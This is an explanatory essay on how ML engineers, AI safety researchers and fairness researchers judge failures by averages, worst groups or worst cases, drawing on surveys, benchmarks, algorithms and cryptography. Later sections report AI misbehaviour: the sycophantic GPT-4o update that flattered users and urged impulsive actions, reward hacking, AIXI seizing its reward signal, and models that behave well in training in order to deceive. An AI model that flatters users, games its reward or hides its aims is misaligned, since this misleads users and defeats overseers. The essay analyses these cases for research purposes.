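# Worst-case, average-case and distributional reasoning in AI safety, fairness research and machine learning

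## Three ways to score a system's failures

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems commonly judge failures in one of three ways. Machine learning engineers, who train systems on data, tend to ask how often a system fails on average. Researchers in AI safety, a field concerned mainly with severe accidents and loss of human control, tend to ask about the worst thing anyone could make a system do. Fairness researchers, who study how automated systems treat different groups of people, ask who bears the errors. All three approaches are reasonable, but they can produce different rankings of the same systems, so people who agree on every fact about a system may still disagree about whether to use it.

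### Definitions

Loss is a number that states how bad a system's output is on one case; higher is worse. If f is the system, x the input and y the correct output, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y).

In the simplest version, an error scores 1 and a correct output scores 0. A designer may also give worse errors higher scores, and how much higher is a matter of judgement.

Expected loss is the average loss over the cases the system will meet:

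R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from a distribution P.

The distribution P describes which cases turn up and how often. Engineers rarely know P, so they estimate the expected loss by averaging the loss over a test set, a sample of cases kept out of training. "Average-case performance" means this average or the corresponding accuracy.

A subgroup is a part of the population that one or more attributes pick out, for example

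g = {people who are women and over 65}.

The expected loss for subgroup g, R(f | g), is the average loss over its members. If the subgroups do not overlap and together cover everyone, the overall expected loss is the average of the group losses, weighted by each group's share of the population. A small group therefore has little influence on the overall loss, however badly the system performs on it.

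Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst. With errors costing 1,

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all g in G, of 1 − R(f | g),

where G is the list of subgroups that somebody has decided to check.

Worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in a stated set S:

W(f, S) = the maximum, over all (x, y) in S, of ℓ(f(x), y).

The set S may contain the inputs in a test set or every input an attacker could type. Writers use "worst case" in several senses, so the phrase is unclear unless they specify S.

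### One example, three rankings

Suppose a public agency must choose among three systems, X, Y and Z. The chosen system would handle one request from each of 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. An attacker can cause a disaster by sending X or Y a certain input that none of the 1,000 people would ever send. Z has no such input.

| System | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average error | Worst-group accuracy | Disaster input |
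|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 (1%) | 20 (20%) | 2.9% | 80% | yes |
| Y | 36 (4%) | 5 (5%) | 4.1% | 95% | yes |
| Z | 54 (6%) | 6 (6%) | 6.0% | 94% | no |

X has the lowest average error, with 29 mistakes against 41 and 60. Y has the highest worst-group accuracy. Z has the lowest worst-case loss when S is the set of inputs available to an attacker. If the agency had taken S to be the 1,000 ordinary requests, worst-case loss would not have distinguished the systems, because each gets at least one request wrong and so scores 1.

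Moving from X to Y adds 27 errors in group A and removes 15 in group B. Arithmetic alone can't determine whether that is a good exchange, but it does show how much the average depends on group sizes. X has the lower average error rate only while group B makes up less than one sixth of the population. Above that share, Y has the lower average, even though neither system has changed. People who care about who bears the errors won't always choose Y, which has the best result for the worst-off group. Someone who wants equal error rates instead would choose Z, where both groups face 6%.

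The average also reflects the disaster if P includes the attacker's input. If that input makes up a fraction q of all requests and the disaster has a loss of D, the expected loss of X and Y rises by roughly q times D. Z has the lowest expected loss of the three once q times D exceeds 0.031. For a disaster as bad as a million ordinary errors, this takes about three such inputs in 100 million requests. No test set of ordinary size would contain one, so in practice an engineer who measures the average will report 2.9% for X and miss the flaw.

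### The three communities

Machine learning engineers usually have a background in computer science, statistics or a related technical subject. They treat a failure as a wrong output and count failures on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with an agreed method of scoring. Most of the wider AI research community puts other worries ahead of extreme outcomes. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and only 3% gave priority to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own, competing survey, only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues approached replied, so the figure is less reliable than the sample size suggests.

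To AI safety researchers, a failure is an event that would leave people unable to correct or stop a system. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the field as concerned mainly with AI capable enough to rival humanity for control. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned their worries into engineering problems. One of these was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. The field has since become much more technical. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, which counts events in the field's history, foundations and strategy fall from 67% of the total in 2005–2013 to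 6% in 2024–2026. The researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* had all studied STEM subjects, most often computer science or mathematics, though they were not a random sample.

Fairness research belongs to the broader field of AI ethics, which also covers privacy, accountability and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers count it as a failure when a system's errors fall mostly on people who were already disadvantaged. They also count failures that error rates don't measure, such as decisions that the people affected cannot contest. The field includes many people with technical training as well as humanities scholars. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the main fairness conference.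 Of the 60 who replied, out of 918 contacted, 75% claimed STEM expertise and 39% claimed expertise in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some claiming both. These figures are rough because few people replied and the conference has changed since.

The vocabulary of published work divides along the same lines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Racial disparity, injustice, lack of recourse and facial recognition were concerns only in the ethics papers. Terms for catastrophic risks and for backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, appeared only in the safety papers.

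The two fields still overlap considerably. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*, and 77 identified with more than one research area (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative), though these areas do not map neatly onto safety and fairness. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, researchers in both fields worry about misleading benchmarks, systems that meet data unlike their training data and, increasingly, deliberate misuse. Safety researchers also use averages. Roytburg and Miller describe them as relying on benchmarks alongside red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A safety team that reports what share of a fixed list of harmful requests a model refuses is estimating an expected loss.

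### How separate safety and ethics research are

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected about 102,000 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of 12 conferences in machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442. They labelled papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed, and labelled authors in the same way based on their papers. The co-author network consists of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

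In this network, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people from the same camp. The share was 73.5% among ties involving a safety author and 68.2% among those involving an ethics author. These three percentages are consistent to the decimal if every tie counted joins authors who are either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors at this step or assigned each of them to a side. This matters because mixed authors were 51% of the network and are the people most likely to connect the camps. On the same reading, pairing authors at random would put about 51% of ties within one camp, and the observed 83.1% is well above that.

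The other headline result is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, though the detailed results count authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration linking a safety author to an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the share was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of research networks, where a few very prolific people connect everybody, and has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

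The results for distance are similarly mixed. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5% under random labels. An appendix to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint puts the share at 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors.

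The labels are also weak. In a check on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the safety keywords wrongly flagged 41.3% of the unrelated papers and the ethics keywords 56%. The study used a language model to remove such papers, and the model's decisions closely matched human judgments, but the division into safety, ethics and mixed still rests on keyword counts. The study also leaves out preprints, a serious omission because much safety research circulates as preprints and blog posts. Most important here, keywords identify a paper's topic, not its method of reasoning. A paper that reports mean accuracy on a set of attacks would count as safety research even though it measures average-case performance. Because the filter removed all other papers, the study also has no figures on ordinary machine learning as a third community.

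Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did include preprints, and they looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. On these scores, 95.4% of papers were "disengaged". Some of these, such as narrow technical papers on noisy data, may have no reason to discuss the other field. Still, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned it. None of the 59 papers that did most to combine the two fields' concerns dealt with robustness to attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers addressed it.

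### Training and habits of reasoning

The evidence only partly supports the view that these differences come from education. On this view, engineers learn to minimise averages, safety researchers learn to think like attackers, and fairness researchers learn from social science to ask who loses.

Researchers have documented a link between field and preferred method. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate ways of studying four AI risks. Technical researchers showed a weaker preference than sociotechnical ones for methods that involve human participants, such as testing a safeguard with real users, over methods such as automated benchmarks. They also collaborated less across disciplines. However, the fields largely agreed on how serious the risks were, and respondents overall placed both biased decisions and human extinction among the higher risks. This agreement is some evidence against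 the idea that training decides which failures people care about, but not strong evidence, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and they recorded people's present research area rather than their degree.

There is some evidence that exposure to a community's ideas matters more than formal education. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence", the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Experts who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned about risk. The causation could run either way, as people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*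 (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit safety community that has its own jargon and relies heavily on reputation. A newcomer to that community could well pick up the habit of worst-case thinking, whatever their degree.

Häggström also considers how safety researchers and ethicists differ in outlook. Many safety researchers, he notes, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and from its offshoot longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. He thinks many ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to fit a risk that would kill everyone into that view. This may be part of why some of them treat talk of extinction as a distraction. Häggström calls these suggestions speculative and says he works mostly on the safety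 side.

There is good evidence that the three communities differ in topics, co-authors and preferred methods. But none of these studies asked researchers to make a choice like the one between X, Y and Z and compared their answers by academic degree, so it is an inference that their training makes them reason from the average, the worst case or the spread of harm. A large share of researchers in both safety and fairness have STEM backgrounds, which suggests that degrees alone would explain rather little of any difference in how they reason.

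## The case for average performance

Engineers have practical reasons for judging a system by its average performance. They can estimate the average from a modest sample and train the system to improve it. The highest loss over all possible inputs is much harder to measure or to reduce through training.

### Empirical risk minimization

Most training follows a rule called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, the engineer searches a family F of candidate systems for the one with the lowest average loss on those examples:

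minimise, over f in F, (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) for i = 1 to n.

In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the figure comes from data. The engineer wants a low expected loss on future cases, R(f), and uses the average loss on the examples as a substitute. The law of large numbers justifies this because, if the examples are independent draws from P, the average loss of any fixed system approaches its expected loss as n grows. Training can still pick a system that has merely memorised its examples, so engineers check the result on a separate test set.

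The average also suits the way neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, each based on a small random batch of examples. The average loss in a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the examples, so the random errors in individual steps tend to cancel. The highest loss in a batch is usually lower than the highest loss overall, and averaging over more batches of the same size doesn't correct this.

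Testing has the same asymmetry. Suppose a system gets 2.9% of 10,000 test cases wrong. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.029 × 0.971 / 10,000) ≈ 0.33 percentage points.

This margin depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on how many people will use the system. No comparable formula exists for a maximum. The highest loss in a sample is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the full set S, and the gap between them depends on cases outside the sample. If an input makes up a fraction q of requests, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing an input that turns up once in a million requests.

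Small improvements in an average also add up to large benefits. If a service answers a billion requests a day, cutting its error rate by one percentage point prevents ten million errors daily. Most users don't necessarily gain, since an average can improve because a few people gain a lot while many lose a little. Engineers expect broad gains because the usual sources of improvement, such as more data and larger models, tend to help with many kinds of request at once, but whether they do is an empirical question.

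### Benchmarks and what researchers reward

A benchmark average gives a field a common scale. Separate laboratories can run their methods on the same items and compare the results, and using the same items cancels out much of the chance variation from how the items were selected. A ranking by worst failure would be far less stable, because one odd item could reverse it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop relying on mean success rates, but they grant in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that these rates provide "a clean optimization target".

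*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence of how much influential research once prized such scores. The researchers read 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences for the qualities that each paper presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 of the papers and generalization, meaning good results on new data or tasks, in 89. None mentioned justice. One paper discussed possible negative effects, one mentioned them in passing, and the other 98 did not mention them.

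Birhane and colleagues also found that these papers consistently defined performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, weighted equally, and never discussed that choice. They object that equal weighting may neglect people who rarely appear in the data. An engineer could reply that any other weighting counts some people's cases more than others', but that is an argument about values, and the papers didn't make it. Birhane and colleagues deliberately sampled influential papers, so their percentages don't describe machine learning research in general.

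*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers far more papers than the earlier study, but in less depth. It used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which fits the earlier result. But authors use abstracts to promote their results, and matching words from a list doesn't show whether "performance" meant an average.

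### Whether average gains carry over

Benchmark averages matter to users mainly if a higher score on one benchmark predicts better results elsewhere. The classic evidence that it does comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed from it, such as newly collected photographs or images with artificial fog. They then plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

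For many pairs of datasets, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data gave almost a straight line. Across 219 models, accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that was long the standard test of object recognition, accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected version of it. Across 162 models tested on satellite images, accuracy on familiar data accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on new data from whichever region of the world each model handled worst, so models that did better on familiar data also did better for the worst-served region.

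The line predicts which model will do better on new data, but that model may still do worse than it did before. Some tasks show no line at all. In one, models looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from their training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can turn negative when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. The pattern is common, but engineers need to check for it in each new setting.

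### Object recognition across countries

A gap between groups can also grow despite a close correlation. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 vision models on DollarStreet and GeoDE, two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world. Accuracy on DollarStreet rose steadily but slowly with accuracy on ImageNet. For each percentage point gained on ImageNet, models gained about 1.4 points on other standard variants of it and only 0.5 on DollarStreet.

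The gains were also uneven. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for photographs from Europe as for those from Africa, and the gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, but better models did not close the gap there either. The tripling sounds worse than it is, because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. If it is right 5% of the time in Europe, it can trail by at most 5 points in Africa. African accuracy also rose, so someone who cares about how well a system works for each person can count this as progress for both regions, while someone who cares about relative disadvantage will see a loss on DollarStreet.

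More recent evidence is mixed on whether better general models narrow such gaps. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, holding total computation fixed. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the usual, mostly Western benchmarks, but it brought significant gains on tests of cultural diversity, and languages that are rare on the web gained more than common ones. The standard averages alone would not have shown these gains.

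Wang and colleagues report that the extra data also reduced disparities in accuracy. Their figures support this better for regions than for income. As the data grew from 1 to 100 billion pairs, the regional gap on GeoDE shrank for all three model sizes, falling from 3.6 to 2.7 points for the largest. The gap between income levels on DollarStreet barely changed for the largest model, from 32.2 to 32.1 points, and only the smallest model showed a clear improvement.

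Results for faces are similarly uneven. *CIFA* (2026), a study of face analysis, found that changing the architecture raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 65.9% to 74.2% in one dataset but left it near 71% in another, where overall accuracy was about 93%. Part of any gap between worst-subgroup and overall accuracy is due to chance, because the lowest score among many small subgroups tends to understate that subgroup's true accuracy.

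The mix of training data seems to matter more than general progress. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on DollarStreet photographs. Its regional gap on DollarStreet fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points, and its average accuracy there rose from 23.5% to 76.8%. On GeoDE, which wasn't used in the retraining, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues improved results for seven rare languages by raising each to 1% of the training data, though results for common languages got slightly worse. In both cases the engineers could still minimise an average, but over data that better represented the people their models had served poorly. This won't always be enough, because ERM can produce high average accuracy but very low worst-group accuracy.

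### What a clean test leaves open

Averages are least informative about rare failures. Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests without failing once. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the general method for finding the highest rate that remains plausible. At 95% confidence, one solves

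(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, the test result is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures daily, though the true rate may be zero.

Drug companies face the same problem when a side effect never appears in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, and the rule also applies to subgroups. This matters for fairness because, if only 50 of the 1,000 tests involved women over 65, finding no failures would only rule out failure rates above roughly 6% for them, 20 times the limit for the whole population.

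Ruling out rarer failures takes impractically many tests. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, an engineer needs about three million tests without a failure. For the disaster input in the earlier example, ruling out a rate of three in 100 million requests would take about 100 million such tests. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs like the ones tested.

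### The GPT-4o rollback

Averages can also mislead about common behaviour if they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

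The new version had done well in most of OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which the company gave a small share of users the new model and compared aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the user data. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

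Training had contributed to the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like agreeable answers, so sycophantic ones could score well in both training and the A/B tests.

This is weaker evidence against averages than it seems. The behaviour was noticeable within days, so an average of the right quantity, such as the share of replies that flatter the user, could probably have revealed it. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its evaluations. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good, thereby conceding that engineers can't always know in advance what to average. A better-chosen average might still have missed rare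 but severe harms to particular users.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, pose another difficulty for averages because the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Researchers distinguish three scores: the average success rate per run, the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k), and the share on which all k succeed (pass^k).

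Consider an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs. If every task is equally hard and the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance of doing a given task correctly eight times in a row. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. With independent runs, every other pattern with this average falls between 43% and 90%. A buyer can't tell from the average alone which of these agents is on offer.

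The share of tasks an agent completes every time can be far below its average success rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of runs. It completed 84.8% of tasks at least once, but only 11.8% on all 20 runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of runs and completed 46.9% of tasks every time, ranking fifth by average and second by consistency. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that average would have produced 20 straight successes on about one task in 50,000, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. A user can learn to avoid those tasks or check the agent's work on them. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks at least once, 93.9%, but only 17.6% every time.

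Coding agents show a similar drop. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one. Many evaluations cannot detect this drop because they report an average based on a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes.

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether reliability improves along with accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded instructions and introduced faults. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Models' estimates of their own chances of success improved, while consistency between runs improved little.

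Part of that flat trend may come from how they measured consistency. For a task with success rate p, their measure is (2p − 1)², which rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on a task scores 0.64 both before and after, and would score zero at 50%. By the stricter test of succeeding every time, the improvement is large. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer models can improve substantially by that test, although it comes from a single benchmark.

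Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average. For ordinary errors, they think the required reliability depends on whether a person reviews the work. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads its code before running it, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

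## The case for worst-case reasoning

An average may no longer hold if the mix of cases changes, or if someone changes it on purpose. A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem. If the loss on every case in a set S is at most b, then

R(f) ≤ W(f, S) ≤ b

for every distribution over S, even one that an enemy picks. The engineer doesn't need to know which cases will turn up. The drawback is that a useful guarantee may be very hard to prove, or may not exist at all. AI safety researchers took the habit of looking for such guarantees from mathematics, the study of algorithms and cryptography, where it has had mixed success.

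### Mathematics and algorithms

A mathematical statement about all numbers is false if it fails for one. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to n = 39, so a benchmark made of those 40 cases would give it a perfect score. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

Computer scientists apply a similar standard to algorithms. They use worst-case analysis, which Roughgarden (2020) defines in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* as summarising an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. The sorting method InsertionSort takes about n steps on a list of n items already in order, but up to about n² steps on other lists. MergeSort takes about n log n steps on any list. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps, compared with up to a trillion for InsertionSort,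 so MergeSort ranks higher on this measure even though it is slower on some lists.

People can use an algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee without first studying their own data, so such guarantees suit general-purpose tools such as a programming language's built-in sorting routine. Roughgarden adds that worst-case bounds are often easier to prove than average-case ones, and that researchers trying to improve them have found thousands of new algorithms.

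But the bounds can mislead, and the most famous example is the simplex method. George Dantzig devised it in the 1940s for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a linear quantity within linear limits, such as the cheapest production plan that fills every order. The permitted solutions form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the result at each step. In practice it is fast even with millions of variables, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. In the standard version of these problems, the method visits every corner of a distorted cube, about 10¹⁵ corners for 50 variables.

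The ellipsoid method has a far better worst-case guarantee than the simplex method, because its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. But it has never been competitive in practice, so anyone who chose it for its guarantee would get slower results. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, offered an explanation. They let an adversary choose the problem, added a little random noise to its numbers, and proved that a version of the simplex method is fast on average over the noise. Slow cases exist, but small random changes to their numbers usually make them fast to solve. Theorists are still refining this account. According to *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the simplex method remains an essential part of all linear programming software. Interior-point methods, however, which came a few years after the ellipsoid method, both have a good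 worst-case bound and are competitive in practice.

Worst-case bounds can also fail to rank algorithms. A computer with a small fast memory needs a rule for which data to discard when it fills up. Every deterministic rule fails every time on some sequence of requests, so all the rules tie in the worst case, even though discarding the least recently used data usually works better than discarding the data that has been in memory longest. Roughgarden attributes this to worst-case analysis having no model of real data. Using it amounts to assuming that someone studies the algorithm and then picks the input that hurts it most, which he considers "rather paranoid" outside security applications. Much of the argument within AI safety is about whether advanced AI counts as one of those applications.

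### Cryptography

In cryptography, the worst-case assumption is often correct. Cryptographers assume that an attacker can read every message and knows the encryption method, and lacks only the secret key. They have also learned not to trust a designer's own opinion of a scheme. As a student in the 1970s, Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher that he thought even governments could not break. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

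Yet cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and a way to generate the hard instances. When computer scientists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it. An algorithm might still solve 99% of instances quickly. Encryption based on such a problem would be insecure, because computers generate keys at random and most users would get one that is easy to break. *Lattice Cryptography* (Micciancio, 2015) quotes a 1996 paper in which Miklós Ajtai complained that "difficult" unfortunately means difficult in the worst case.

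The same paper by Ajtai supplied a remedy for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The task is to find unusually short steps between grid points, which is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. Ajtai described a way to generate random lattice problems and proved that any method for solving them could also be used to solve a related problem on any lattice. The proof gives a procedure that converts the given lattice into random-looking problems, runs the supposed solver on them and uses the answers to find short steps in the original. Regev's survey *Lattice-based Cryptography* explains that the solver needs to succeed only a small fraction of the time. So if no efficient algorithm can handle every lattice, random instances are hard to solve too.

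This worst-case to average-case reduction makes the assumption weaker and easier to believe, but does not prove it. Micciancio and Regev's chapter *Lattice-based Cryptography* notes that lattice problems are not NP-hard (as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check) when the approximation is coarse enough, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Hardness assumptions can also fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement in December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

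It also matters which lattices the worst case covers. Several current standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, discusses a separate quantum attack that exploits this structure and does not work on unstructured lattices. A reduction's guarantee covers only the family of lattices it starts from, so the hardness of lattices in general gives little assurance if structured lattices turn out to be easier. The attack is not currently a practical threat, because at real key sizes it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible.

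A result like Ajtai's would be very valuable for AI because ordinary testing could then rule out rare disastrous failures. Any system with such a failure would also have to fail often on random tests. Researchers have no general result of this kind for neural networks.

### The security mindset

Security specialists also have a more informal habit, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described in *The Security Mindset* (2008). Engineers usually think about how to make things work, but Schneier says that security requires thinking, as a criminal would, about how to make them fail. His example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove the items are theirs. When Schneier heard of it, his first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

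Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for bringing this habit to AI. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which sets out the case, concedes an important difference: if the designers succeed, the AI will not be an adversary. The similarity is that a system that maximises a score searches for whatever option scores highest, so a designer who predicts its behaviour is implicitly claiming that no other option, however strange, scores higher. The article's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would do better by seizing the signal for itself. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition requires.

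The article also argues that a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs to find one that withstands every attack, and a record of failed attacks is only probabilistic evidence that the next will fail. For this reason Yudkowsky wants researchers to presume that a new safety proposal is flawed until it has survived a sustained attempt to break it. He also wants them to take exotic failures seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any crash as a security flaw because the program has done something they did not intend. Similarly, a bizarre case that breaks a safety method may show that the method is wrong in general, even if the case would never arise.

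This argument is weaker for existing systems than the example of AIXI suggests. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every possible plan, and no computer could run it. The point about search applies more directly to reward hacking in training. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a mild example of reward hacking.

### Several reasons to assume the worst

People assume the worst for different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) separates arguments for doing so that he thinks his colleagues often confuse. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.) These arguments call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. The table gives the reply Shlegeris recommends in each case, and what an opponent would then have to show.

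| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" | What would defeat the argument |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary is searching for a way through | Such an action is rare, but the adversary will look for it | There is no adversary, or it cannot find such an action |
| Most options that a blind process could pick are bad | The scenario is in fact likely | Evidence that bad options are less common |
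| A solution for hard conditions also works in easier ones | Perhaps, but the solution would hold either way | Proof that the harsh assumptions make the problem insoluble |
| Extra work does most good in worse-than-expected worlds | Yes, but that is where effort counts | Evidence that effort counts for more elsewhere |
| Many unlikely failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing | A low combined risk, or a prohibitive cost of prevention |

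Shlegeris admits to having mixed up the first two himself. If an AI is trying to cause harm, blocking half of its possible strategies achieves little, because it will use one of the others. The training process has no such aim. If half of the models it might find were aligned, there would be an even chance of getting an aligned one, and making bad models rarer would reduce the danger in proportion. Evan Hubinger and colleagues have argued, however, that training is more likely to produce a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training only to get past it, than a reliably aligned one.

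The third reason to assume the worst case is to find a method that works whether or not it occurs. Cryptographers design private communication on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads everything, so that it stays private whether or not anyone is listening. Similarly, some alignment researchers assume that they will have no tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, although they expect to have some, so that their method won't depend on such tools.

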